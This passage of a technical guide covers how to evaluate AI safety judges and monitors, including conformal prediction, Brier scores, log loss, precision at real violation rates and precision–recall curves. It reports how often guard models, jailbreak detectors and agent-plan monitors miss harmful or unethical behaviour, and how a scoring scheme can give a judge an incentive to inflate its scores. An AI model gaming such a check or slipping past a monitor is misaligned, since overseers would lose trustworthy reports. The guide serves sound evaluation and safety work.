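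Among the guard models, ShieldGemma flagged only 3.8% of benign items but missed 50.2% of harmful ones, partly because its policy covers just four types of harm. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of benign items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones. WildGuard was more balanced, flagging 13.1% and missing 10.9%, but its training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks.

### Separate conformal guarantees for each class

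Splitting results by true label is sound when the aim is a guarantee for each class and nobody interprets the result as calibration. Conformal prediction can provide such guarantees. It gives each output a set of possible labels rather than a single verdict. For a safety judge, the set may contain "violation", "compliant", both or neither.

1. Take n labelled outputs that played no part in building the judge. For each one, calculate one minus the probability that the judge gave to the true label.
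2. Sort these values from smallest to largest and use the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
3. For each new output, include every label for which one minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new outputs come from the same source as the labelled ones, at least 90% of the sets will contain the true label on average, even if the judge isn't calibrated. The share of sets that contain the true label is usually called coverage, but we call it "label coverage" below to distinguish it from the share of outputs that a system decides without human review.

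The guarantee applies to all outputs together, so it can hold even when coverage is very low for violations. On the example data, almost 98% of the values in step 1 are 0.001, so the cut-off is 0.001. Replies scored 0.001 get the label "compliant", and the other 2,000 replies get an empty set. Label coverage is 97.9% overall, which is above the target, but 0% for violations.

The class-conditional version, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, calculates a separate cut-off for each class from its labelled examples. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, compared the two versions on four sets of chemical compounds. For each of ten random splits of a set, they trained a model on half the compounds, used a quarter to find the cut-offs and tested on the rest. The target was 90%.

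| Data set | Share in rare class | Label coverage of rare class, usual version | Label coverage of rare class, separate cut-offs | Average labels per set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| BBBP (entry to the brain) | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Tox21 (toxicity test) | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| ClinTox (toxicity in clinical trials) | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

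In ClinTox, the usual version included the right label for only 4.2% of the toxic compounds. Separate cut-offs raised this to 94.6%, but the average set grew from 0.99 labels to 1.75, so most sets contained both labels and did not show whether the compound was toxic.

The ClinTox percentages are rough, because each test split had only about 28 toxic compounds. Rounding in step 2 causes some of the overshoot above 90%. With 28 toxic compounds for finding the cut-off, step 2 rounds up to the 27th value, which gives an expected label coverage of about 27/29, or 93%.

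Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov explain the failures of the usual version with simple arithmetic. If overall label coverage is exactly 90%, then

90% − rare-class coverage = (common share / rare share) × (common-class coverage − 90%)

In ClinTox, non-toxic compounds outnumber toxic ones 12.2 to 1, so if overall coverage is fixed, each extra point of label coverage for non-toxic compounds lowers coverage for toxic ones by 12.2 points. In the example data, compliant replies outnumber violations 199 to 1, and label coverage of 90.45% for compliant replies would meet the overall target even if no violations were covered.

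They also found that a model pretrained on millions of molecules did better than the others on BBBP, with 72.4% label coverage of the rare class under the usual version. They attribute this to better calibration on rare cases, but better discrimination could explain it equally well.

#### Applying separate cut-offs to judge A

Judge A gives almost 20% of violations its lowest score. If all 500 violations are used to find the cut-off and the target is 90%, every reply's set therefore has to include "violation". The 98,000 low-scoring replies would get both labels, so the guarantee would hold but would be of no practical use.

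A target of 80% for violations works much better. The 2,000 replies scored 0.10 or higher are labelled "violation" and the rest "compliant". These labels are correct for 402 of the 500 violations (80.4%) and for 98.4% of compliant replies. But only a fifth of the replies labelled "violation" are violations, because the guarantee, like recall, covers the share of violations caught and does not limit false alarms.

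Setting a separate cut-off for violations requires at least nine labelled violations for a coverage target of 90%, and at least 99 for a target of 99%. The labelled violations also have to be representative of all violations. If they all came from replies that judge A had flagged at a threshold of 0.5, a cut-off that seemed to meet the 90% target would cover only 70% of all violations.

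## Brier scores for rare violations

The Brier score is the average squared error over all outputs. It rewards honest scores, unlike the same average taken over violations alone. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier as the first attempt to design a measure that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

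A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each combination of score and outcome. It is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose a reply has probability p of being a violation and the judge gives it a score of s. The expected squared error is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on s, and (s − p)² is zero only when s = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

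Judge A's squared errors add up to 157 on the 500 violations and 379 on the 99,500 compliant replies, for a total of 536 and a Brier score of 0.00536. Judge B, which assigns every reply a violation probability of 0.005, gets 0.00498. Lower is better, so judge B has the better score even though it can't distinguish violations from compliant replies.

### Skill relative to a constant score

Both results look tiny because violations are rare. A judge that gives every reply a score equal to the prevalence has a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.00498 when π = 0.5%. Judge B is exactly this judge. The skill score measures improvement over it:

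skill = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π))

A skill of 1 means that every score matches its label, and 0 means that the judge does no better than always predicting the violation rate. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* uses the same baseline, dividing the Brier score by that of a system that always outputs each class's share of the data.

| Judge | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---:|---:|
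| Scores everything 0 | 0.00500 | −0.005 |
| Judge B | 0.00498 | 0 |
| Judge A | 0.00536 | −0.08 |
| Judge A, corrected | 0.00352 | +0.29 |

The last row uses the corrected scores from the previous section. The corrected judge A and judge B both have an ECE of 0, but their Brier scores differ clearly.

Baranovski (2026) shows in *One Curve, Different Weights* that a calibrated judge's skill equals its average score on violations minus its average score on compliant outputs. The corrected judge A averages 0.296 on violations and 0.004 on compliant outputs, so its skill is about 0.29.

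### Murphy's decomposition

The skill of judge A rises from −0.08 to +0.29 without any change in how it ranks replies. A decomposition published by Allan Murphy in 1973 shows where the difference comes from:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the score and the violation rate at that score. Resolution is the average squared gap between the violation rate at each score and the overall prevalence π, so it is large when the judge sorts replies into groups with very different violation rates. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which depends only on the data.

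| Score from judge A | Outputs | Violation rate | Outputs × (score − rate)² | Outputs × (rate − π)² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 98,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.052 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.60 | 500 | 0.20 | 80.0 | 19.0 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.50 | 101.3 | 122.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 183.6 | 145.3 |

Dividing the totals by 100,000 gives a miscalibration of 0.00184 and a resolution of 0.00145. With an uncertainty of 0.00498, the Brier score is 0.00184 − 0.00145 + 0.00498, which comes to 0.00536 when computed from the unrounded terms. Judge A's scores contain information about which replies break the rule, but their inflation raises the Brier score by more than that information lowers it. Perfect recalibration removes the miscalibration and leaves the resolution, which is 29% of the uncertainty.

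When a judge gives many different scores, the team has to group them or fit a curve to estimate the violation rates. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) fits a curve that never falls as the score rises, which avoids choosing bins. Small samples still inflate both miscalibration and resolution, much as they inflate ECE. With 2,000 random labels, each term would be about 0.0002 too high for judge A on average, though the two errors cancel in the Brier score.

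### An average over all thresholds

Judge A has negative skill, but for most safety rules an operator would do no better by ignoring it, because the Brier score gives weight to decisions that the operator would never make.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, connect the score to decisions. For a threshold c, they charge c for each false flag and 1 − c for each miss:

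loss at c = c × false flags + (1 − c) × misses

With these weights, c is the right threshold for a calibrated judge. At c = 0.05, a miss counts 19 times as much as a false flag, as in the earlier blocking example.

The Brier score is twice the average of this loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, divided by the number of outputs. One reply at a time, the reason is easy to see. A violation scored s is missed at every threshold above s, and adding up 2(1 − c) over those thresholds gives (1 − s)². A compliant reply scored s is wrongly flagged at every threshold below s, and adding up 2c gives s². (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 when they state the theorem, although it appears in their proof. It doesn't affect rankings.)

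At a threshold of 0.05, judge A makes 1,598 false flags and misses 98 violations, so its loss is 0.05 × 1,598 + 0.95 × 98, or 173. Judge B flags nothing and misses all 500 violations, so its loss is 0.95 × 500, or 475. Judge A therefore does better at this threshold, even though judge B has the better Brier score. The next table splits each judge's total squared error by threshold.

| Thresholds | Cost of a miss relative to a false flag | Judge A | Judge B |
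|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 0.10 | over 9 | 35 | 93 |
| 0.10 to 0.35 | 1.9 to 9 | 131 | 194 |
| 0.35 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 1.9 | 369 | 210 |
| 0.95 to 1 | under 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 536 | 498 |

Judge A is better at every threshold between 0.001 and 0.35, which includes the thresholds suited to operators who consider a miss between 2 and 999 times as bad as a false flag. Judge B has the better overall Brier score because of its results at thresholds between 0.35 and 0.95. As Baranovski points out, the score gives a threshold of 0.9 as much weight as one of 0.05, even for someone who uses only one of them. A threshold of 0.9 implies that wrongly blocking a compliant reply is nine times as bad as letting a violation through, and few operators would write a safety rule on that assumption.

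The medical statisticians Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers raised the same objection in 2017, arguing that the Brier score is unsuited to clinical decisions because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues reproduced their simulation, in which 20% of patients have the disease. A highly sensitive test had a Brier score of 0.41, about twice as bad as the 0.20 for assuming that nobody was ill. But at a threshold of 5%, the test was the most useful of the eight options.

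Accuracy is even narrower, since it reflects the loss only at a threshold of 0.5. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, where over half of the papers on two-class problems used it.

### Restricting the range of thresholds

Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss only over thresholds that the operator might plausibly use. The calculation needs nothing more than ordinary Brier scores:

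1. Choose the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, a and b.
2. Raise every score below a to a, lower every score above b to b, and compute the Brier score.
3. Do the same for a perfect judge, whose scores before this adjustment are 1 for violations and 0 for compliant outputs.
4. Subtract the second result from the first and divide by 2(b − a). This gives the average loss per output.

Suppose the operator considers a miss 9 to 49 times as bad as a false flag, so that the threshold lies between 0.02 and 0.10. Judge A's adjusted Brier score is 0.004749, and the perfect judge's is 0.004448. The difference divided by 0.16 is 0.00188, or an average loss of 188 per 100,000 replies. The same calculation gives 470 for judge B.

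The choice of range can also change which trained model looks best. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk. Guidelines suggest thresholds from 1.66% to 3% for offering preventive treatment. One model, adapted to a 2% threshold during training, had the worst Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the other three). But it had the best restricted score on thresholds from 1.66% to 3% (0.000545, against 0.000662).

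*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) replaces the hard limits with a smooth curve that gives some thresholds more weight than others. This also gives a proper measure, but Flores and colleagues object that experts find it difficult to say how spread out the weights should be. A lower and an upper limit are easier to agree on.

#### Why these scores stay proper

As in the blocking example, flagging a reply at threshold c is worthwhile only if the probability p that it is a violation is above c. A judge that reports p therefore makes the right decision at every threshold, however the thresholds are weighted. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the general result that any non-negative weighting of thresholds produces a proper score.

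As the previous section showed, weighting outcomes gives a judge an incentive to exaggerate, because the weights change the penalties without changing the threshold. If the evaluator counts each miss ten times at c = 0.5, a judge that estimates a violation probability of 0.1 can reduce its expected penalty by reporting 0.5.

Selecting cases by forecast rather than by outcome can create similar incentives. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing two systems on heavy rain. If the agency counts only hours when either system forecasts at least 20 mm, one system's developers can raise its forecast to 20 mm to include an hour in which they expect it to beat the other. If only one system's forecasts decide which hours count, its developers can cap them at 19.9 mm and avoid the comparison. Comparing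 two judges' Brier scores only on replies that one of them flagged has the same weakness. To avoid this, Taggart keeps all the cases and splits the squared error by threshold, as in the table above.

Restricted scores are proper but not strictly proper, because they don't measure differences outside the chosen range. With an upper limit of 0.10, judge A's scores of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.95 all count as 0.10. Perfect recalibration halves judge A's highest score but lowers its average loss only from 188 to 174. A team that also uses the judge's scores to count violations still has to check the high scores separately.

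### Log loss

Log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label), is also strictly proper. It weights each threshold c by 1 / (c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.05 counts about five times as much as one of 0.5. Thresholds below 0.10 account for 6% of judge A's Brier score but 33% of its log loss.

This is enough to reverse the ranking. Judge A's log loss is 0.0217 and judge B's is 0.0315, so judge A has a skill of +0.31 on this measure. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. An operator who hasn't decided which thresholds matter can't determine which judge is better by collecting a larger sample.

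Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that log loss should replace the Brier score entirely. In his main example, an event happens one time in ten. A forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.25, even though a forecast of 0 rules out something that happens regularly. In his second example, the probability is 1 in 1,000, and a forecast of 0 again scores better than one of 1 in 400.

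The conflict with intuition that Jewson describes is a disagreement about which decision thresholds matter. When the true probability is 0.10, a forecast of 0 leads to wrong decisions at thresholds below 0.10, and a forecast of 0.25 leads to wrong decisions at thresholds between 0.10 and 0.25. The second range is wider, so the Brier score penalises the forecast of 0.25 more. Most safety operators mainly care about low thresholds, so they should prefer the forecast of 0.25.

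#### A score of zero on a violation

A serious practical drawback of log loss is that a single violation scored 0 makes it infinite, however good the judge's other scores are. If judge A reported 0 instead of 0.001 for its 98,000 low-scoring replies, its Brier score would still be 0.00536, but the 98 violations in that group would make its log loss infinite. Exact zeros are quite likely when a judge states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100.

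Dimitriadis and colleagues compare real forecasts of solar flares from two sources. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but their log loss was infinite, while Trinity's was 0.587. Dimitriadis and colleagues also quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a zero probability for a very unlikely event as "an unforgivable sin".

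The usual fix is to replace zeros with a small number, but the choice of number can change which judge scores better. If the evaluator replaces judge A's zeros with 10⁻⁶, judge A's log loss is 0.0275, which is better than judge B's. With 10⁻¹⁵, it is 0.0478, which is worse than judge B's. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used the Brier score because forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 were fairly common in its data and no adjustment was easy to justify.

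Flores and colleagues also define a log loss restricted to a range of thresholds. It avoids the problem by raising every score below the range's lower limit to that limit. The operator sets the limit by judging how bad each kind of error is, which is much better than using a software default.

### Common misreadings

Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, describes five mistakes that medical researchers make with the measure. One is assuming that a perfect model scores 0. A patient with a 20% risk may or may not fall ill, so even a model that knows every true risk has a positive Brier score, and a result of 0 suggests an error. This applies less strictly to safety rules, because the reply already exists when the judge reads it and a clear rule may leave little room for doubt. A Brier score of 0 is still suspicious, though, because a random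 sample of 200 replies from the example data has a 37% chance of containing no violations, and a judge that gives every reply a probability of 0 would then look perfect.

Another mistake is to compare Brier scores from different data sets. In Hoessly's simulations, a model that overestimated every patient's risk of osteoporosis by 0.1 had a typical Brier score of 0.064, while predictions that matched each person's true probability of smoking scored 0.168. The first score was lower because osteoporosis was rarer. Similarly, a judge that always outputs the prevalence gets a Brier score of 0.233 on a benchmark that is 37% unsafe and 0.005 on the example traffic.

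The skill score adjusts for prevalence but not for how difficult the cases are. Hoessly simulated two populations, each with an average risk of 50%. Perfect predictions had a Brier score of 0.200 in the population where most risks were close to 50%, while noisy predictions had a better (lower) score of 0.179 in the population where risks were more spread out. As with ECE, a team should compare judges on the same labelled outputs.

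A low Brier score doesn't show good calibration either, as in the case of judge A. It also doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Hoessly added 0.1 to every prediction in one simulation and randomly added or subtracted 0.1 in another. Both sets of predictions had a Brier score of 0.176, but only the first overestimated the total number of cases. Comparing expected and observed totals would detect this difference.

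The remaining two mistakes are assuming that a model with a Brier score close to the baseline, π(1 − π), is useless, and that no reasonable model can score above it. Hoessly found that perfect predictions of osteoporosis, which affected 7% of patients, improved on the baseline by only about 0.011. By chance, good predictions can also score above it. In simulations with 300 patients whose true risks ranged from 0 to 20%, perfect predictions did worse than the baseline 6% of the time. Judge A is above the baseline because its high scores are inflated, but it is still useful at low thresholds.

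Chance matters even more when violations are rare. With labels on 2,000 randomly sampled replies, the difference between the Brier scores of judges A and B has a standard error of 0.0017, more than four times the true difference of 0.0004. Judge A, whose true Brier score is worse, would get the better score in about two samples out of five. The difference in their losses at a threshold of 0.05 is easier to detect because it is 0.0030 per reply, about twice its standard error of 0.0014.

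## Precision and recall at the real violation rate

After choosing a threshold, an operator needs to know what share of flags are correct (precision) and what share of violations the judge catches (recall). Unlike recall, precision depends on how common violations are, so a test set with a higher violation rate than real use can make precision look far better than it will be.

Let R be recall and F the false-positive rate, which is the share of compliant outputs that the judge flags. Out of N outputs, the judge correctly flags πRN and wrongly flags (1 − π)FN, so

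precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

As calculated earlier, judge A's recall at a threshold of 0.5 is 70% and its false-positive rate is 0.65%. On a test set with equal numbers of violations and compliant replies, its precision would be 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.0065), or 99.1%. At the real prevalence of 0.5%, its precision is 35%. The error rates are the same, but precision is lower because real traffic has 199 compliant replies for every violation.

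At this prevalence, false flags limit precision more than misses do. If judge A caught every violation, its precision would rise from 35% to 43%. If it instead made half as many false flags, its precision would rise to 52%. The table shows the formula's results at other prevalences.

| Prevalence | Flagging scores of 0.95 | Flagging 0.60 and above | Flagging 0.10 and above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
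| 5% | 91% | 85% | 73% |
| 1% | 67% | 52% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 9% | 5% | 2% |

The three thresholds look almost equally good on a balanced set, but at a violation rate of 0.1%, one has more than three times the precision of another.

The formula assumes that R and F are the same in the test set and in traffic, which is often false. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set one jailbreak detector's threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts from a curated collection. On benign prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on which language model the detector was monitoring. For a detector with 90% recall and a prevalence of 0.5%, raising F from 5% to 27% would cut precision from 8% to under 2%.

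### Reporting precision at a stated prevalence

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors that read the early steps of an AI agent's plan, each harmless on its own, and predict whether the agent will go on to do something unethical. Because the benchmark's plans come in ethical and unethical pairs, the paper recalculates precision for a population in which 8% of plans are unethical.

| Monitor | Unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% prevalence |
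|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |

The developers set a standard they call lenient, which was to miss at most 25% of unethical plans with at least 70% precision. No monitor met it. The 8% prevalence comes from studies of harmful user queries. The developers acknowledge that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave, and use it as the closest available proxy. If the prevalence were 0.5% instead, a monitor that performed as Gemma3-27B did at 8% would have a precision of only about 3%.

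GPT-5.4's 100% also needs an interval. The model made no false flags on about 1,000 ethical plans, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 0.3% (the one-sided 95% limit). If its measured recall is accurate, its precision could be as low as 95% at a prevalence of 8% and 54% at a prevalence of 0.5%.

Reporting precision at several prevalences is more informative than reporting it at one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of deepfake attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions through. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks, 8.3% at 0.1% and 0.9% at 0.01%. Ho, Khushu and Raza recommend reporting precision over the plausible range of prevalences, and separately for kinds of request with different attack rates. They also recommend that the false-positive rate reflect ordinary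 traffic rather than deliberately difficult benign cases.

Suppose earlier audits put the prevalence of violations between 0.3% and 0.8%. For judge A, the team could then report a recall of 70%, a false-positive rate of 0.65%, and a precision of 24% at the low end of the prevalence range and 46% at the high end. The team should also include the uncertainty in the false-positive rate. The earlier interval for that rate, 0.35% to 1.11% from 2,000 labelled compliant replies, widens the possible precision to between 16% and 62%.

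If the judge is already running on the traffic, labelling a random sample of its flags is a better way to estimate precision than using the formula. The earlier sample of 100 flags, 35 of them violations, gave a range of 26% to 45% for precision without any assumption about prevalence. The formula is for predicting precision before deployment, or in a population whose flags nobody has labelled.

Ho and colleagues also suggest checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are more common, to improve precision. For the dosage rule, we could similarly run the judge only on replies that mention medicines. This improves precision only if it removes replies that the judge would have wrongly flagged. If all of judge A's false flags are on replies about medicines, leaving out other replies raises π and F together, and precision stays at 35%.

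### The precision–recall curve

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. Judge A has four distinct scores, so its curve has four points.

| Lowest score flagged | Flags | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 500 | 50% | 50% | 0.25% |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 70% | 35% | 0.65% |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | 80.4% | 20.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |

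Average precision summarises the curve in one number. It multiplies the precision at each point by the recall gained since the previous point, then adds up the results:

0.50 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.104 × 0.201 + 0.196 × 0.005 = 0.34

A judge that scored replies at random would have an average precision of about 0.005, the prevalence, and a perfect one would have 1.

The main alternative is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant reply, with ties counting as half. Judge A's area is 0.90, compared with 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

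Judge A's ranking has an ROC area of 0.90 but an average precision of 0.34. The last step of the ROC curve, where the false-positive rate rises from 1.6% to 100%, contributes 0.89 of the 0.90. No operator would work in that range, because it means flagging tens of thousands of compliant replies. Average precision has the opposite weakness, since the 98 violations in the lowest group add only 0.001 to it.

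| Judge | Area under ROC curve | Average precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge A | 0.898 | 0.34 |
| 125 compliant replies move from 0.95 down to 0.60 | 0.898 | 0.43 |
| 49 missed violations move from 0.001 up to 0.10 | 0.946 | 0.36 |

Halving the false flags at the top score leaves the ROC area unchanged to three decimal places. Finding half of the missed violations barely changes average precision, though this may well be the more valuable improvement for a safety rule.

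### Tied and coarse scores

Judge A's tied scores limit the operator's choices. Reviewers might be able to check 750 replies, but no threshold flags exactly that many, because lowering it from 0.95 to 0.60 raises the number of flags from 500 to 1,000. The operator can instead flag all the replies scored 0.95 and a random half of those scored 0.60. On average, 300 of the 750 flagged replies will be violations, which gives a precision of 40% and a recall of 60%.

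Choosing at random within a tied group works badly at the bottom of the scale. To raise recall from 80% to 90%, the operator would have to flag half of the 98,000 replies scored 0.001. There would then be 51,000 flags in total, and precision would fall to 0.9%. A straight line between the last two points of the curve puts precision at 10% for the same recall, so drawing the curve with straight lines can greatly overstate precision.

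Software often joins the points on a precision–recall curve with straight lines, although this is incorrect. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) compared ten tools that compute the area under this curve (AUPRC). In one test, a classifier gave only yes-or-no answers about whether a blood cell was of a particular type. The ten tools produced six different areas, from 0.416 to 0.684. Most of the tools agreed on the area under the ROC curve, where straight lines are correct.

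Judge A's area varies just as much.

| Method | Area for judge A |
|---|---:|
| Steps, as in average precision | 0.34 |
| Expected precision when ordering ties at random | 0.36 |
| Straight lines, starting from the first point's precision | 0.38 |
| Straight lines, starting from a precision of 100% | 0.51 |
| Ties kept in file order, with violations listed first | 0.69 |

The last method is an outright error, but Chen and colleagues found a tool that uses it to handle ties. A team comparing two judges should use the same method for both and state which one it used. Even then, joining points with straight lines would favour a judge with coarse scores over one with many distinct scores.

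The problem is worst for judges that give almost every output a score near 0 or 1, such as the language models described earlier that answer in JSON. These judges have only one useful threshold, so a single pair of precision and recall values is as informative as a full curve. Running the judge several times on each output and using the share of "violation" verdicts as the score would provide more thresholds, if the verdicts vary between runs.

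### Why the curve cannot show calibration

The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing judge A's scores with the observed violation rates, as in the earlier correction, makes the judge perfectly calibrated but leaves the same replies tied and the groups in the same order. The curve therefore stays the same, and so do the average precision of 0.34 and the ROC area of 0.90.

Changing a judge's scores does not affect its precision-recall curve if the order and ties stay the same. Judge A could score its four groups 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, predicting about 96,000 violations instead of 500, and have the same curve. Judge B is perfectly calibrated but has an average precision of 0.005 and an ROC area of 0.5, the same as a judge with no information.

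The correction changes how many replies a given threshold flags. A threshold of 0.5 flags 1,000 replies before the correction and 500 after it, which raises precision from 35% to 50% and lowers recall from 70% to 50%. A team that compares two versions of a judge at the same threshold could mistake the higher precision for better discrimination. Comparing them at the same recall, or at the same number of flags, avoids this mistake.

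### The debate over precision–recall and ROC summaries

Machine-learning researchers often say that precision–recall summaries are better than ROC summaries when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for this in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated a classifier that found 500 of 1,000 positive cases and wrongly flagged 160 of 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives, the ROC plot stayed the same, but false positives rose to 1,600 and precision fell from about 76% to 24%.

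They also tested five programs that search for microRNA genes, on data with 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. The program with the best ROC area (0.886) had an area of only 0.054 under the precision–recall curve. Another program had a lower ROC area (0.772) but nearly twice the area under the precision–recall curve (0.106). Someone who looked only at the ROC area would have chosen a program whose top-ranked candidates were probably less reliable.

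McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general preference for precision–recall areas. They prove that the ROC area weights all false positives equally, while the precision–recall area divides the false-positive rate at each threshold by the share of all cases that score above it. For judge A, this share is 0.5% at the top score and 2% at 0.10, so the false-positive rate counts four times as much at the top score as it does at 0.10. They conclude that the choice should depend on which errors matter, and that rarity alone is no reason to prefer either area.

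They recommend the precision–recall area when false positives are the main concern, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests, and the ROC area when misses are worse or when nobody knows how people will use the model. They also reviewed the literature and found 424 papers that stated the usual preference. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only sources that did not make the claim.

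Selecting for precision–recall area can also favor groups with more positive cases. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positive cases, and repeatedly changed the ranking to improve either the ROC area or the precision–recall area. Improving the precision–recall area mostly helped the group with more positives, and in one version it made the ranking worse for the other group. Results on four real data sets were mixed, although the effect tended to grow with the difference in prevalence. A safety team that selects judges by average precision could end up with one that works well in languages where violations are common and poorly elsewhere.

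Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply to Saito and Rehmsmeier in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They argue that the ROC curve hides nothing, because anyone can calculate precision from a point on the curve and the prevalence, using the formula above. They also show that no simple adjustment makes precision–recall areas comparable between populations. For example, Judge A's average precision is 0.90 on a balanced set, 0.34 at a prevalence of 0.5% and 0.06 at 0.05%. Dividing these values by the random baseline doesn't make them comparable, because the ratios are about 2, 68 and 116.

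To compare the highest-scoring cases, Richardson and colleagues suggest computing the ROC area only up to a low false-positive rate, and use 10% in their example. That limit is much too high for a rare violation, because at a 10% false-positive rate even a judge that caught all 500 violations in the example data would have a precision of less than 5%. A limit of 1% or 2% would be more suitable for judge A.

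Opinion remains divided on which summary measure to use. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends the full ROC area and calls both the precision–recall area and the partial ROC area "inadvisable". But *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, chose average precision as its main measure because a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases, and reported the ROC area as well. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that the ROC and precision–recall areas favour the same model if its curve is at least as good everywhere, so the choice between them matters only when the curves cross.

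For a safety rule, neither area is a good basis for a decision. McDermott and colleagues' advice would favour the ROC area, because missed violations are usually worse than false flags. But for judge A, that area mostly measures performance at thresholds that would flag much of the traffic. A team that knows roughly how many flags it can handle should compare judges by their recall at that number of flags. If it instead knows the relative harm of missed violations and false flags, it can use the loss over a restricted range of thresholds from the previous section.

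### Raising precision at MagicSchool

Precision can be extremely low in production. MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and uses 21 language-model judges to check their output, each looking for one kind of failure, such as a mishandled crisis or excessive praise. The judges don't block anything, but analysts spend time reviewing their flags. Rohlfs and colleagues had a second model re-examine all 140,000 failures the judges flagged in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. It confirmed only 6% of them. The second model may have been wrong about some, so the true precision may differ from 6%, but the flags were clearly unreliable.

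The team now runs most judges several times on the same output, up to five, and flags the output only if every run finds a failure. It also chose the judge model separately for each kind of failure. It rewrote many of the rules to exclude judgement calls and minor lapses, and to stop a single checklist item from triggering a flag.

The team tested the old and new judges on responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 2,482 synthetic prompts. The old judges made 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. The new ones made 88 flags, of which 43 were correct, a precision of 48.9%. Because 21 judges read each response, there were about 52,000 verdicts. On that basis, the false-positive rate fell from about 7.6% to 0.09%. The 43 confirmed failures were only 0.08% of the verdicts, so a false-positive rate of 7.6% produced far more false flags than correct ones.

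The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the exact figures are uncertain. The team checked the new flags entirely by hand but the old ones partly with fixed rules, which may have rejected some real failures. It also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, so the new precision is probably somewhat higher than it would be on fresh cases. Neither figure measures precision on live traffic. The team didn't test the three changes separately, although its records suggest that rewriting the rules helped most.

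#### The check on severe failures

Making a judge flag less often can always raise precision, but it lowers recall. To check for this, the team wrote 570 severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge, and people reviewed every one. The new judges caught all of them, while the old ones had caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the judge.

Perfect results on such small sets don't rule out misses. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 95.4% for the judge with 79 cases and 73.5% for the one with 12. The team also used these cases to choose the final settings, and rejected any version of the most critical judges that missed one. Those judges had to score perfectly to be selected, so their scores are not independent test results.

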